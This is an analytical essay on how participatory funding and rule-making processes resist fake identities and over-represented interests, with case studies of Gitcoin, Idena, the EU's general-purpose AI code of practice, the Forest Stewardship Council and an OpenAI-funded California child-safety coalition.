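Gitcoin had trouble finding out which groups its donors belonged to. It considered using public blockchain records of the events they had attended and the organisations they had joined, but only about 20 percent of donors had any. It then tried putting donors in the same group only if they had given to exactly the same set of projects. Miller, Weyl and Kanich report that Gitcoin dropped this scheme because colluders could each add small gifts to a different set of other projects. In a round with ten projects, 512 accounts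 could all support the same project and each be in a different group.

The version that Gitcoin adopted treats every project as a group, and donors belong to each project they support in proportion to how much they give it. This makes it more expensive to disguise accounts as unrelated donors. If two accounts each give $1 to project P and nothing else, they add nothing to P's match. If one also gives $1 to project Q and the other gives $1 to project R, they look different enough to add $1 to P's match, half of what they would have added under plain quadratic funding. If the donations to Q and R were only 10 cents each, the accounts would add about 18 cents.

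The attacker loses the money given to Q and R unless they also control those projects. This could happen in practice, since Gitcoin had already identified attackers with several grants as a problem in round 9.

The discount also affects honest donors. A round manager told Miller, Weyl and Kanich that it penalises people who independently reach the same conclusions about which projects deserve money. In a consultation about AI, members of a disability organisation might agree on many rules because they have had the same bad experiences with chatbots, and a similar formula would discount their agreement too.

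### Evidence that the discount works

Between late 2023 and the 2025 paper, organisers used cluster matching, alone or blended with quadratic funding, in 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds, which distributed about $4 million. All eight round managers whom Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed thought cluster matching distributed money better. Half also worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a donation no longer guaranteed a larger match.

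These are opinions about fairness and usefulness from a small group. The new formula also did better in the researchers' simulations, but these measured total welfare among 25 simulated donors in five groups and did not include fake accounts. One of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the version it uses.

Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested the effect of fake accounts using donation data from a round with just over 4,000 donors. They simulated the ten largest donors to each project splitting their gifts among as many as 100 accounts each. In the worst case, 1,000 new accounts raised a project's share of the funding by only 0.2 percentage points under cluster matching. They tried many ways of splitting the gifts, but acknowledge that real attackers may find better ones.

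They also compared how much money each defence would have moved between projects in round 19. Passport's stamps alone would have moved about 9,600 DAI (a digital currency worth about a dollar). Cluster matching would have moved another 180,000, and about 227,000 when combined with the scoring model. These figures measure only how much each method changed the results. To judge whether the changes were right, a team member gave each project a legitimacy score from 1 to 5, which the post calls "hand-wavey". The projects that lost money tended to have low scores.

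Gitcoin later claimed that suspicious activity fell by about 60 percent in round 23, but less activity would also look suspicious if donors had learned to disguise their ties.

### Paying people to pass Idena's tests

Idena tried to make sure that each account belonged to a different person. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers its history from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all participants worldwide had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed photographs in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Bots could not create accounts this way during that period, though Ohlhaver and colleagues warned that newer AI models might be able to. A quick participant could keep two accounts going, or very occasionally three.

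Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each account's rewards, and an account lost its verified status if anyone withdrew that money. A buyer therefore had to worry that the seller had kept a copy of the secret key and would withdraw the money after the sale.

So operators paid people to take the tests and controlled the accounts themselves. Some used modified versions of Idena's software that hid the secret keys from the test-takers. Each account earned roughly $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where they confirmed the practice. An operator who paid an Indonesian the median wage for that half hour would have kept more than $1.60 of a $2 reward. One Russian operator claimed to have found more than 500 people.

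In March 2021, Idena let operators register their accounts openly as a pool. A pool needed only one computer instead of one for each account, but it had only one vote in decisions about the network. Registration made many pools visible, and Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 that had ever contained more than 100 accounts.

Ohlhaver and colleagues looked for signs that somebody else held the participants' keys. Accounts in the same pool carried out transactions simultaneously or one after another, and they sent the operator money they had earned before joining. Operators often sent the rewards on to cryptocurrency exchanges instead of returning them to the accounts. All 31 pools showed such signs, with minor exceptions. The researchers counted pools that had sent money to each other as one, which left 23 operators. By May 2022, these 23 controlled at least about 40 percent of Idena's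 accounts and 48 percent of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19 percent of the accounts.

An operator who holds other people's keys is not necessarily exploiting them. Participants may have chosen to let an operator manage their accounts because running a computer continuously and exchanging tokens for local money is a nuisance. Operators told Idena that they were providing a service. The blockchain does not record payments made outside it, so voluntary cooperation and control by a "puppeteer" can look the same in its records.

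Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that if thousands of people had knowingly handed over their keys, there should have been advertisements for the service and complaints about operators who didn't pay. They found neither. This is fairly weak evidence, because people who were paid in cash and knew little about Idena might not have complained on its forums whether or not they had handed over their keys knowingly. The operators' statements are stronger evidence. Two operators, who together had about 14 percent of all accounts, confirmed that they paid people to take the tests, and an Egyptian operator shared images of children taking them. None of this shows how much participants in the other pools understood.

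The 40 percent could also be too low. Ohlhaver and colleagues did not trace the transactions of 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts, which held another 21.5 percent of the total. But they may have overcounted shared ownership, since independent operators can also send each other money. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens. Their data come from a public blockchain, so others can check the transactions but not the private messages.

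The pools had much less influence over votes than over money. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held about 61 percent of accounts but 2.4 percent of the votes, because each pool had one vote. People with independent accounts held 27 percent of accounts and 89 percent of the votes, and they were able to change the system. Like cluster matching, the one-vote rule discounted people who acted together.

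It worked because the operators wanted money more than votes. Registering a pool cut their costs without reducing its rewards, so they had good reason to reveal which accounts they controlled. If an AI consultation discounted known associates, anyone who wanted to change its outcome would have good reason to hide them. Idena's operators could also have withdrawn accounts from their pools and regained the votes after three rounds, though Ohlhaver and colleagues saw nobody do this.

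Renting may replace selling once a system makes accounts hard to sell. World ID has had the simpler problem of sales, with credentials allegedly sold for as little as $30. More frequent checks might stop such sales, but they did not stop renting on Idena, where participants took a test every few weeks and still acted for somebody else.

### Rules that give nobody a reason to split

Organisers could choose a rule under which nobody can gain by taking part with more than one identity, instead of detecting extra identities. Economists call such a rule false-name-proof.

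Whether people gain by splitting into several identities depends on what each identity costs. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give the example of a reward of 10, taken here as dollars, shared equally among all the identities that claim it. Three other identities are taking part, and each identity costs 10 cents to create. A player with one identity makes $10/4 − $0.10 = $2.40, and a player with two makes $20/5 − $0.20 = $3.80. Profit is highest with 14 identities, at about $6.84. If identities cost more than $1.50 each, one would be best. For Idena's operators, an identity cost half an hour of somebody's time at local wages.

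If anyone can create identities for free, a false-name-proof rule has to ignore most of the information in the number of supporters. Joel_m and umarkhaneth show this for matched donations. Suppose nobody can gain by splitting a donation between two accounts. Alice and Bob could be two accounts belonging to Charlie, so the formula must treat their gifts like a single gift from Charlie. The same argument applies to Charlie and the next donor, and so on until there is only one donor left. Quadratic funding gives a single donor no match, so a version that fully resisted splitting would never match any donation.

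Voting has a similar problem. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite a result about choosing a set of items from a list, as one might choose principles for a chatbot. If a rule is false-name-proof, gives nobody a reason to misstate their preferences, respects unanimous choices, and treats all voters and all items alike, it must either include every item with at least one supporter or exclude every item with at least one opponent. Any threshold in between would give somebody a reason to invent voters. With 1,000 voters, a principle with 999 supporters would get the same result as one with a single supporter.

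Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, add to false-name-proofness the requirement that nobody should do better by not voting. When voters may rank the options in any order, no voting rule can meet both requirements and also treat all the options alike. When voters are choosing a set of items, the prospects are better if preferences are separable, meaning that whether a voter wants one item doesn't depend on which others are chosen. People's views about chatbot rules often aren't separable. Someone might accept a rule requiring the chatbot to answer medical questions, but only if another rule requires it to recommend seeing a doctor.

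If each vote requires some money or time, a voting rule can again take into account how many people support each option. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe earlier work on choices between two options under this condition, where the best false-name-proof rule becomes almost certain to choose the majority's option as the number of voters grows. But honest voters also have to spend the money or time, and those who can't spare it won't be counted.

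## Seats for stakeholder groups: drafting the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company can be represented several times in a consultation without inventing people or renting identities. It can set up a subsidiary, join a trade association and fund a research institute, all of them real and legal, and each can ask for its own place. This is possible wherever organisations take part, as they did when the European Union drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025.

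General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the companies that develop them, known as providers, to document them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also look for "systemic risks" and reduce them. Lawmakers left these duties vague because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, they added general-purpose AI to the bill late. Formal technical standards would have taken too long, so lawmakers relied on a code of practice to supply the detail. Providers don't have to sign the code, but those that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its drafters therefore had to settle technical questions and also questions of value, such as which harms every provider of the most powerful models must look for.

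### Who could take part

The European AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, invited applications in the summer of 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for four classes of applicant.

| Class | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|
| Model providers | Existing or planned operations in the EU, and evidence that they meet the Act's definition of a provider |
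| Companies that build on others' models ("downstream providers") and industry associations | Existing or planned operations in the EU, and a legitimate interest in the code |
| Academics and other independent experts | Relevant expertise |
| Civil society and rights holders' organisations | A presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represent an affected group |

Every organisation also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of bodies that lobby its institutions. Academics took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Only the organisations in the last row had to prove that they represented a wider group, with evidence such as articles of association or membership records. The AI Office encouraged those that represented only themselves to work through a larger body, but each model provider could have its own place.

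Participants could join any of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, reducing those risks, and companies' internal risk management. They commented in online meetings or in writing but had no vote on the text, so their influence depended on persuading the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs who read the comments and wrote the drafts. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from academics and other independent experts. They were unpaid, had to declare their interests, and could not have a financial stake that might affect their independence.

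Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) gives nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting. The Commission's page on the process lists the types of participant but not how many there were of each. The closest substitute is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by LobbyControl and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the model providers on the reported invitation list, so there were probably a little over 30 providers, or about 8 percent of the organisations.

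The chairs produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The final code contains 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, some technology companies' representatives complained that it went beyond the AI Act and others welcomed the changes, while civil society groups saw improvements but were still dissatisfied. Meta refused to sign the code.

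### The charge of privileged access

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. That was true by number of organisations. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the developers had far more influence, because the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. Euronews (2025) reported the charge on 30 April, while the chairs were still working on the final text.

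The two groups, which have both campaigned for stricter rules, based their report on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. But the Commission's own documents confirm that access was unequal. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the fourth round of provider workshops for the last week of March 2025. Civil society organisations got one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told attendees at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

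In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool, and voted for one another's questions. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though some participants said it occasionally avoided controversial ones. In Corporate Europe Observatory's account, these votes were the only point at which having more people directly gave a group more influence. An interest group with 50 people in the meeting could have pushed its question above one backed by 40 independent participants, though nobody has reported that this happened.

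Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up later to find possible allies. Without a list, participants could not easily tell whether several speakers had the same employer or funder. Her organisation complained to the Commission about the rushed procedure, in which participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The rush was hardest on small organisations, where one or two people often had to follow the whole process.

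Some organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, walked out. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that their presence helped the Commission present the result as legitimate.

The campaigners also objected to the contractors that supported the AI Office. Wavestone, a French consultancy, had won an award as a Microsoft partner. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers. The third contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), is a think tank whose corporate members include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to insiders, the contractors reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. A summary that makes an objection sound minor could affect a draft, but the campaigners present no example of this.

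Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may still be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the two groups then took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

### Why providers had their own meetings

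Before the workshops began, the European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that it was holding separate ones for providers because they are the code's main addressees under Article 56 of the AI Act and would have to apply it. The article, as reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, lets the AI Office invite all model providers to participate, while civil society, industry and academia "may support the process". Lawmakers therefore created the unequal status, although the article does not require separate workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society without having to.

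Drafters also need technical knowledge that few people outside the companies have. The chairs acknowledge in the introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they drew on the experience of providers as well as working group members. Without such advice, they might have required a safety test that no company could carry out. But companies have an interest in claiming that a test is impractical, and outsiders have difficulty checking that claim.

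This argument is much stronger for some questions than for others. A provider knows how long an evaluation takes and what it costs. But it has no special authority on whether illegal discrimination is serious enough that every provider should assess it, and people who have experienced discrimination might have more to contribute on that question.

Neither reason explains why other participants should not know what the providers told the chairs. In October 2024 the Commission promised to give everyone high-level minutes, and it repeated the promise in its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). According to the campaigners' sources, participants had not received the minutes by the time of the April report. The workshops also followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so even with minutes a rights group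 could have answered an argument but not learned which company had made it.

Towards the end, some companies may have had still better access. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that the Commission met bilaterally with a few leading US companies and showed the latest version of the text only to them. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission. If their account is right, no one else could have given the chairs informed objections to that version.

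### Discrimination in the second and third drafts

The second draft divided risks into two tiers. Providers had to assess and reduce the systemic risks in the first tier, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but only had to consider those in the second. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was in the first tier. In papers they sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that addressing it become optional.

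In the third draft, the chairs moved it to the second tier. A provider would now need to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express concern.

The change matches the request, but the chairs may have had other reasons to make it. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to "high-impact capabilities" and refers to reasonably foreseeable effects, so the new conditions were close to the wording of the law. A chair could have decided, without any contact with Google, that discrimination by ordinary software did not meet that definition. But the definition also includes harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have kept discrimination in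 the first tier.

Political pressure could also explain the change. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would add no "extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the code a week earlier, so the promise may itself have resulted from lobbying. A US government letter against the code is a less plausible cause, because the press first reported it at the end of April, after the third draft.

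The known papers went to member states, whose representatives met the chairs separately. Even if the papers caused the change, this would not show that the provider workshops did. Providers excluded from the workshops could still have lobbied the 27 governments.

One match also doesn't show how often the companies failed. Suppose they asked for 20 changes that would weaken the code, and the chairs, who wanted a shorter text, weakened half of all the measures regardless of who had asked. The companies would get ten of their requests without having any influence. An investigator who looked only at those ten would conclude that the companies got everything they asked for.

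A better test would compare how often each group got its way on disputed provisions. If, for example, model providers prevailed on 15 of 20 and rights groups on five, the providers' advantage would need explaining. Researchers would still have to allow for the strength of each side's arguments and for what the law permitted. They have plenty of material, since the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. A short published reason for each important change would make the comparison easier.

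The identical wording is better evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or drew on a common source, than that they controlled the chairs. Competing companies may agree on a request for good reasons. But anyone who treated the two papers as independent assessments would have counted one argument twice.

The copyright provisions also changed in line with company objections. Google and Microsoft objected to checks on data obtained from third parties, and the third draft replaced "copyright due diligence" with reasonable efforts to get adequate information. Rights holders had wanted stricter technical measures but, as Marcelin and Apraxine note, disagreed about what should replace robots.txt, a file that lists the pages web crawlers should avoid. A single seat for rights holders would have hidden that disagreement.

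The providers did not get everything they wanted in the final code. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, the chairs of the Parliament's working group on the AI Act acknowledged the pressure from lobbying but thought the text balanced industry's concerns with civil society's demands. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS objected to the closed-door process with industry but still considered the final text a significant step for fundamental rights. The evidence here shows that providers had better access and won some concessions, but it does not show the lasting control that would amount to capture.

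Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence about whether the final code was too strict for a powerful company, because Meta announced its decision in February, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that providers used the threat of not signing as leverage, because officials had come to measure the code's success by the number of signatures. No allocation of seats can remove that leverage, but the Commission could have reduced it by making clear that it would approve a strict code without the signatures or write its own rules, both of which the AI Act allows.

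### Several places for one interest

The four classes allowed one company to have several voices without lying on any application. Suppose a company that trains a model takes part as a provider. Its subsidiary, which sells software built on the model, joins as a downstream provider. A trade association to which the company belongs joins as an industry organisation, and a professor whose laboratory the company funds joins as an independent expert. If a research institute that the company supports also gets in, the company has ties to five participants, counting itself, while a federation that speaks for thousands of writers has one place.

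The conditions for entry would not reveal this, because they establish that the organisation exists, operates in the EU or has relevant knowledge, but not that it is independent of the others. The AI Office required the chairs to declare their interests, but its call contains no similar requirement for ordinary participants.

Similar overlaps exist elsewhere in EU lobbying. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* reports that DigitalEurope, an association that includes all the largest technology companies, and Microsoft's German branch made similar requests about the definition of personal data. In technical standards, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) notes that a vice-president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm, chairs the international group on AI standards. Only 9 percent of the members of the European committee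 that writes standards for the AI Act come from civil society organisations.

Connected participants do not always represent the same view. CEPS has many members with conflicting interests, and its researchers may reach conclusions that some of them dislike. A trade association with 200 members does not just repeat what one of them wants. If organisers merged every pair of participants with a financial tie, charities that happen to share a foundation as a donor would no longer be represented separately.

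Organisers could instead merge bodies with the same owner, and make the others publish their main funders and any clients with a stake in the result. Participants could then judge how independent a supporter is. This would have required a public list of participants and a rule that people disclose who drafted their submission.

The labels are also open to dispute. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warns that the code could hamper innovation and describes the working groups as led by "members of civil society", although the AI Office had appointed their leaders as independent experts. If organisers had reserved a fixed share of places for civil society, a provider could have cited this description to argue that the chairs already filled part of that share.

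### Fixed votes for each chamber

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, weights votes so that an interest can't gain voting power by adding members. Members join an environmental, social or economic chamber. As the FSC describes it, each chamber has a third of the vote, divided equally between members from the global North and South. Each of the six sub-chambers therefore has a sixth of the total vote, however many members it has.

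In the table's hypothetical example, each sub-chamber starts with 100 members, and its members have equal votes. A timber company then brings in 100 northern subsidiaries or allies that always vote with the economic chamber.

| Where the 100 newcomers join | Economic side's share, one vote per member | Economic side's share, fixed chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Before they join | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Economic chamber, North | 42.9% | 33.3% |
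| Social chamber, North | 42.9% | 41.7% |

In the second row, the newcomers dilute votes only in their own sub-chamber, so the environmental and social chambers lose nothing. The company now controls half of the sub-chamber, or 8.3 percent of the total vote. The other northern businesses' votes are each worth half as much as before, which gives those businesses a good reason to object to fake or duplicate members.

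In the last row, the newcomers pass themselves off as social organisations, and the protection largely disappears. They take half of the northern social vote and add it to the economic chamber's third. A smaller sub-chamber would require fewer newcomers. If it had only 20 real members, 20 newcomers would gain the same 8.3 percentage points. Fixed weights stop an interest from gaining influence by adding members to its own chamber, but they give it a reason to seek places in another chamber.

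The division between North and South limits the damage, because newcomers who join only the northern half of the social chamber can never control more than half of that chamber's vote. If there were 100 of them, they would have a quarter. If a motion needed a majority in every chamber, they could then block it with the help of a third of the genuine social vote, instead of the half that opponents would normally need.

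Who is placed in which chamber therefore matters a great deal. Companies are fairly easy to place, and an FSC document required members of the economic chamber to apply its principles in their own operations. Individuals and research institutions are harder. The FSC leaves their placement to its board, which gives the board some influence over the balance of votes. FSC's *UK members*, a 2019–20 list, has individuals in all three chambers. It puts the Woodland Trust in the environmental chamber and the National Trust, a conservation charity with large landholdings, in the social one, though there are reasonable arguments for other placements.

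The chambers also put each organised interest in a strong position to block changes. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* reports that motions pass only with consensus among the three chambers, and that critics accuse the wood industry of using this to veto important reforms. Its main example from the 2022 meeting is a decision to relax a rule on turning forests into plantations. If Earthsight describes the procedure correctly, the environmental and social chambers must also have agreed to that decision, so an industry veto cannot explain it.

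Nobody voted in the drafting of the EU code, but organisers could have fixed each stakeholder class's share of the workshops and of the ten questions in each meeting. An additional trade association would then have taken speaking time from other companies instead of from writers or rights groups. But somebody would have had to decide whether 30 model providers deserve as much time as hundreds of other organisations, and how to classify a think tank with corporate members. Fixed shares would also not have helped people with no organisation to apply for them, such as children. For its next code, on transparency for AI-generated content, the Commission largely repeated the procedure it had used for this one, again with eligible stakeholders and chairs appointed by the AI Office.

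## A child-safety coalition funded by OpenAI: who may speak for people who have not organised

Children have no organisation of their own that could apply for a seat when somebody writes rules for chatbots, so adults speak for them, usually without asking them. In early 2026 OpenAI funded a coalition of child-safety organisations in California, some of which said they had not known where the money came from. The coalition wanted to shape a law rather than a model's training, but a developer that reserved a seat for children in a consultation would have to choose among similar spokespeople.

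### Two rival measures and a merger

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews films, apps and other products for families, sponsored AB 1064, a California bill on companion chatbots. These chatbots can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, and the legal definition is broad enough to cover ChatGPT. The bill would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In October Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, and vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) attributes the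 veto to a multimillion-dollar industry campaign.

California's voters can also pass laws directly, if a proposal's sponsors collect enough signatures to put it on the ballot. Common Sense filed such a proposal that autumn. In December OpenAI filed a competing one, which largely repeated existing law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). Under both texts, if both measures passed, only the one with more "yes" votes would take effect. If 55 percent of voters had approved Common Sense's stricter measure and 58 percent had approved OpenAI's, the stricter one would have had no effect.

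On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits, and stop their chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with minors. It left out two parts of Common Sense's original measure: a ban on students' smartphones in schools, and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. OpenAI promised at least $10 million for the campaign. The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot* credits that figure to the Wall Street Journal. The sum was modest by California's standards, since Uber, DoorDash and other gig companies spent $200 million on a ballot measure there in 2020.

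The partners have described their roles in the measure differently. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the text and that OpenAI supported it. Its founder, James Steyer, argued that a single proposal would avoid confusing voters. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2026) claimed "leadership" on the measure.

### Who knew about the money

In April 2026 the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reported that OpenAI was the only funder of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) summarises the investigation in detail. It appeared on the blog of a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around online age checks, so the company has a commercial reason to oppose laws that require them. By Zukas's account, three OpenAI lawyers formed the political committee behind the coalition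 on 8 January, the day before the merger became public.

In February the campaign wrote to child-safety groups and described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in a legally required notice in small print on an attached flyer. That month Common Sense met groups that opposed the measure. The partners then put the measure on hold and turned to the Legislature, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

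In March the campaign asked some of the same groups to endorse a list of general principles, which the Standard considered vague but fairly uncontroversial. The small-print notice was gone, and the emails did not mention OpenAI. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations and a website that did not name its funder.

Two of the 14 resigned after they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third said it first heard of the connection from the Standard. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out before joining and declined. Futurism quotes him as saying he did not want OpenAI "to write their own rules for how they interact with children". Some California Assembly members also disputed the coalition's emails, which had named their offices as collaborators. They told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

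Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The website and emails are documents, and California requires political committees to file records of their officers and donors. Golin spoke on the record, as did Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence and said the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing". But the most widely repeated complaint comes from a non-profit leader whom the Standard did not name. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* quotes this person as describing "a very grimy feeling" about the discovery and calling the emails "pretty misleading", though not outright lies.

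Futurism reports that organisers had no indication of OpenAI's role, but this seems too strong for anyone who received the February flyer. None of these accounts cites an instruction to hide the funding, and the other 11 members may have known who was paying and not minded. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a local television report that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, which suggests that the coalition existed before OpenAI became involved.

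Gizmodo and Zukas also suggest that Sam Altman could profit from mandatory age checks, because World ID, the identity scheme he co-founded, could sell them. That may have been a motive, but nobody has shown it was. The law California eventually passed makes such sales less likely, because it requires chatbot companies to rely first on an age signal that parents set up on a child's device.

### From ballot measure to law

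On 18 March, the day after the coalition's debut, a group of child-safety, civil society and technology policy organisations sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the ballot measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, argued that the measure offered protections that were too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. The letter noted that at least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and said that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules".

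The measure was still on hold when the June deadline for the November ballot passed. By then lawmakers were working on SB 1119, a bill that built on the measure's framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The committee's list of supporters on 1 July included Common Sense but not OpenAI or the coalition. OpenAI endorsed the bill on 28 August, in a letter that mentioned its work on the ballot measure but not the coalition.

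The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its authors called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him. They call the bill a "serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

Critics of the ballot measure got much of what they wanted. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, lets children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, sue. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. A teachers' union and two children's advocacy groups had asked for something similar, though they also wanted to prohibit simulated friendship.

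OpenAI had reasons to be pleased too. The law does not stop minors from using companion chatbots, and it lets users aged 16 and over have chatbots that remember earlier conversations, provided the company installs certain safeguards. In its letter, OpenAI defends this kind of memory as useful for safety and learning. As with the EU's code of practice, this overlap does not show that the company's lobbying caused the result.

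These events fit astroturfing better than capture. The coalition's member organisations were real, unlike many of the people named as authors of comments to US regulators, but it presented itself as a community effort and did not say who had set it up. OpenAI did not gain lasting control of the organisations or of the Legislature, which capture would require.

### Why large groups often don't organise

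Parents and children far outnumber the people who own or run AI companies, yet a company had to organise them. The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who paid nothing, so each person has a reason to let others pay. This matters less in a small group with large stakes, where one member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

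Suppose a proposed chatbot rule would cost one company $50 million and be worth $20 to each of five million families. Together the families have $100 million at stake, twice as much as the company. Suppose also that each side could get its way by spending $10 million, and that every dollar adds equally to its chance of success. A contribution of $20 then raises that chance by two in a million.

| | Stake of each | Total stake | Expected return on a $20 contribution |
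|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $50 million | $50 million | $100 |
| Five million families | $20 | $100 million | less than a hundredth of a cent |

If every family gave $2, they could pay for the whole campaign and each gain $20. But no family gains by giving its $2, whatever the others do. Ten companies with a stake of $5 million each would have a milder version of the problem, because each would get back only half of what it spent on its own. They could also meet and notice if one of them hadn't paid, which helps explain why trade associations are common.

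Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something that others don't get, such as a magazine or legal help. This underestimates how often people give money out of concern for others. Many parents support child-safety groups even though their own donation changes almost nothing. But such groups often depend on a few large donors. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American interest groups in the early 1980s and found that most citizens' groups had needed money from outside patrons to get started. A company that offers to pay for an advocacy campaign is therefore meeting a real need.

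Olson's argument fits casual users of chatbots better than it fits children. Casual users could organise but have too little at stake to bother. Some children have a lot at stake, including their lives, but a ten-year-old cannot found an association, sign a contract or hire a lobbyist. Some teenagers campaign, but a 15-year-old activist is an adult three years later and has to hand over to somebody new. In both groups, few people are in a position to object when a stranger claims to represent them.

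### Advocates who neglect their own members

An advocate that takes no money from companies may still not speak for everyone in its constituency. In *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), the political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 national organisations in the United States that represented women, racial minorities or people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at 40 of them. She asked how active they were on issues that affected most of their constituents, and on issues that mainly affected an advantaged or a disadvantaged part of them. For women's organisations, examples included affirmative action in higher education, which mainly affected relatively advantaged women, and welfare reform, which mainly affected disadvantaged women.

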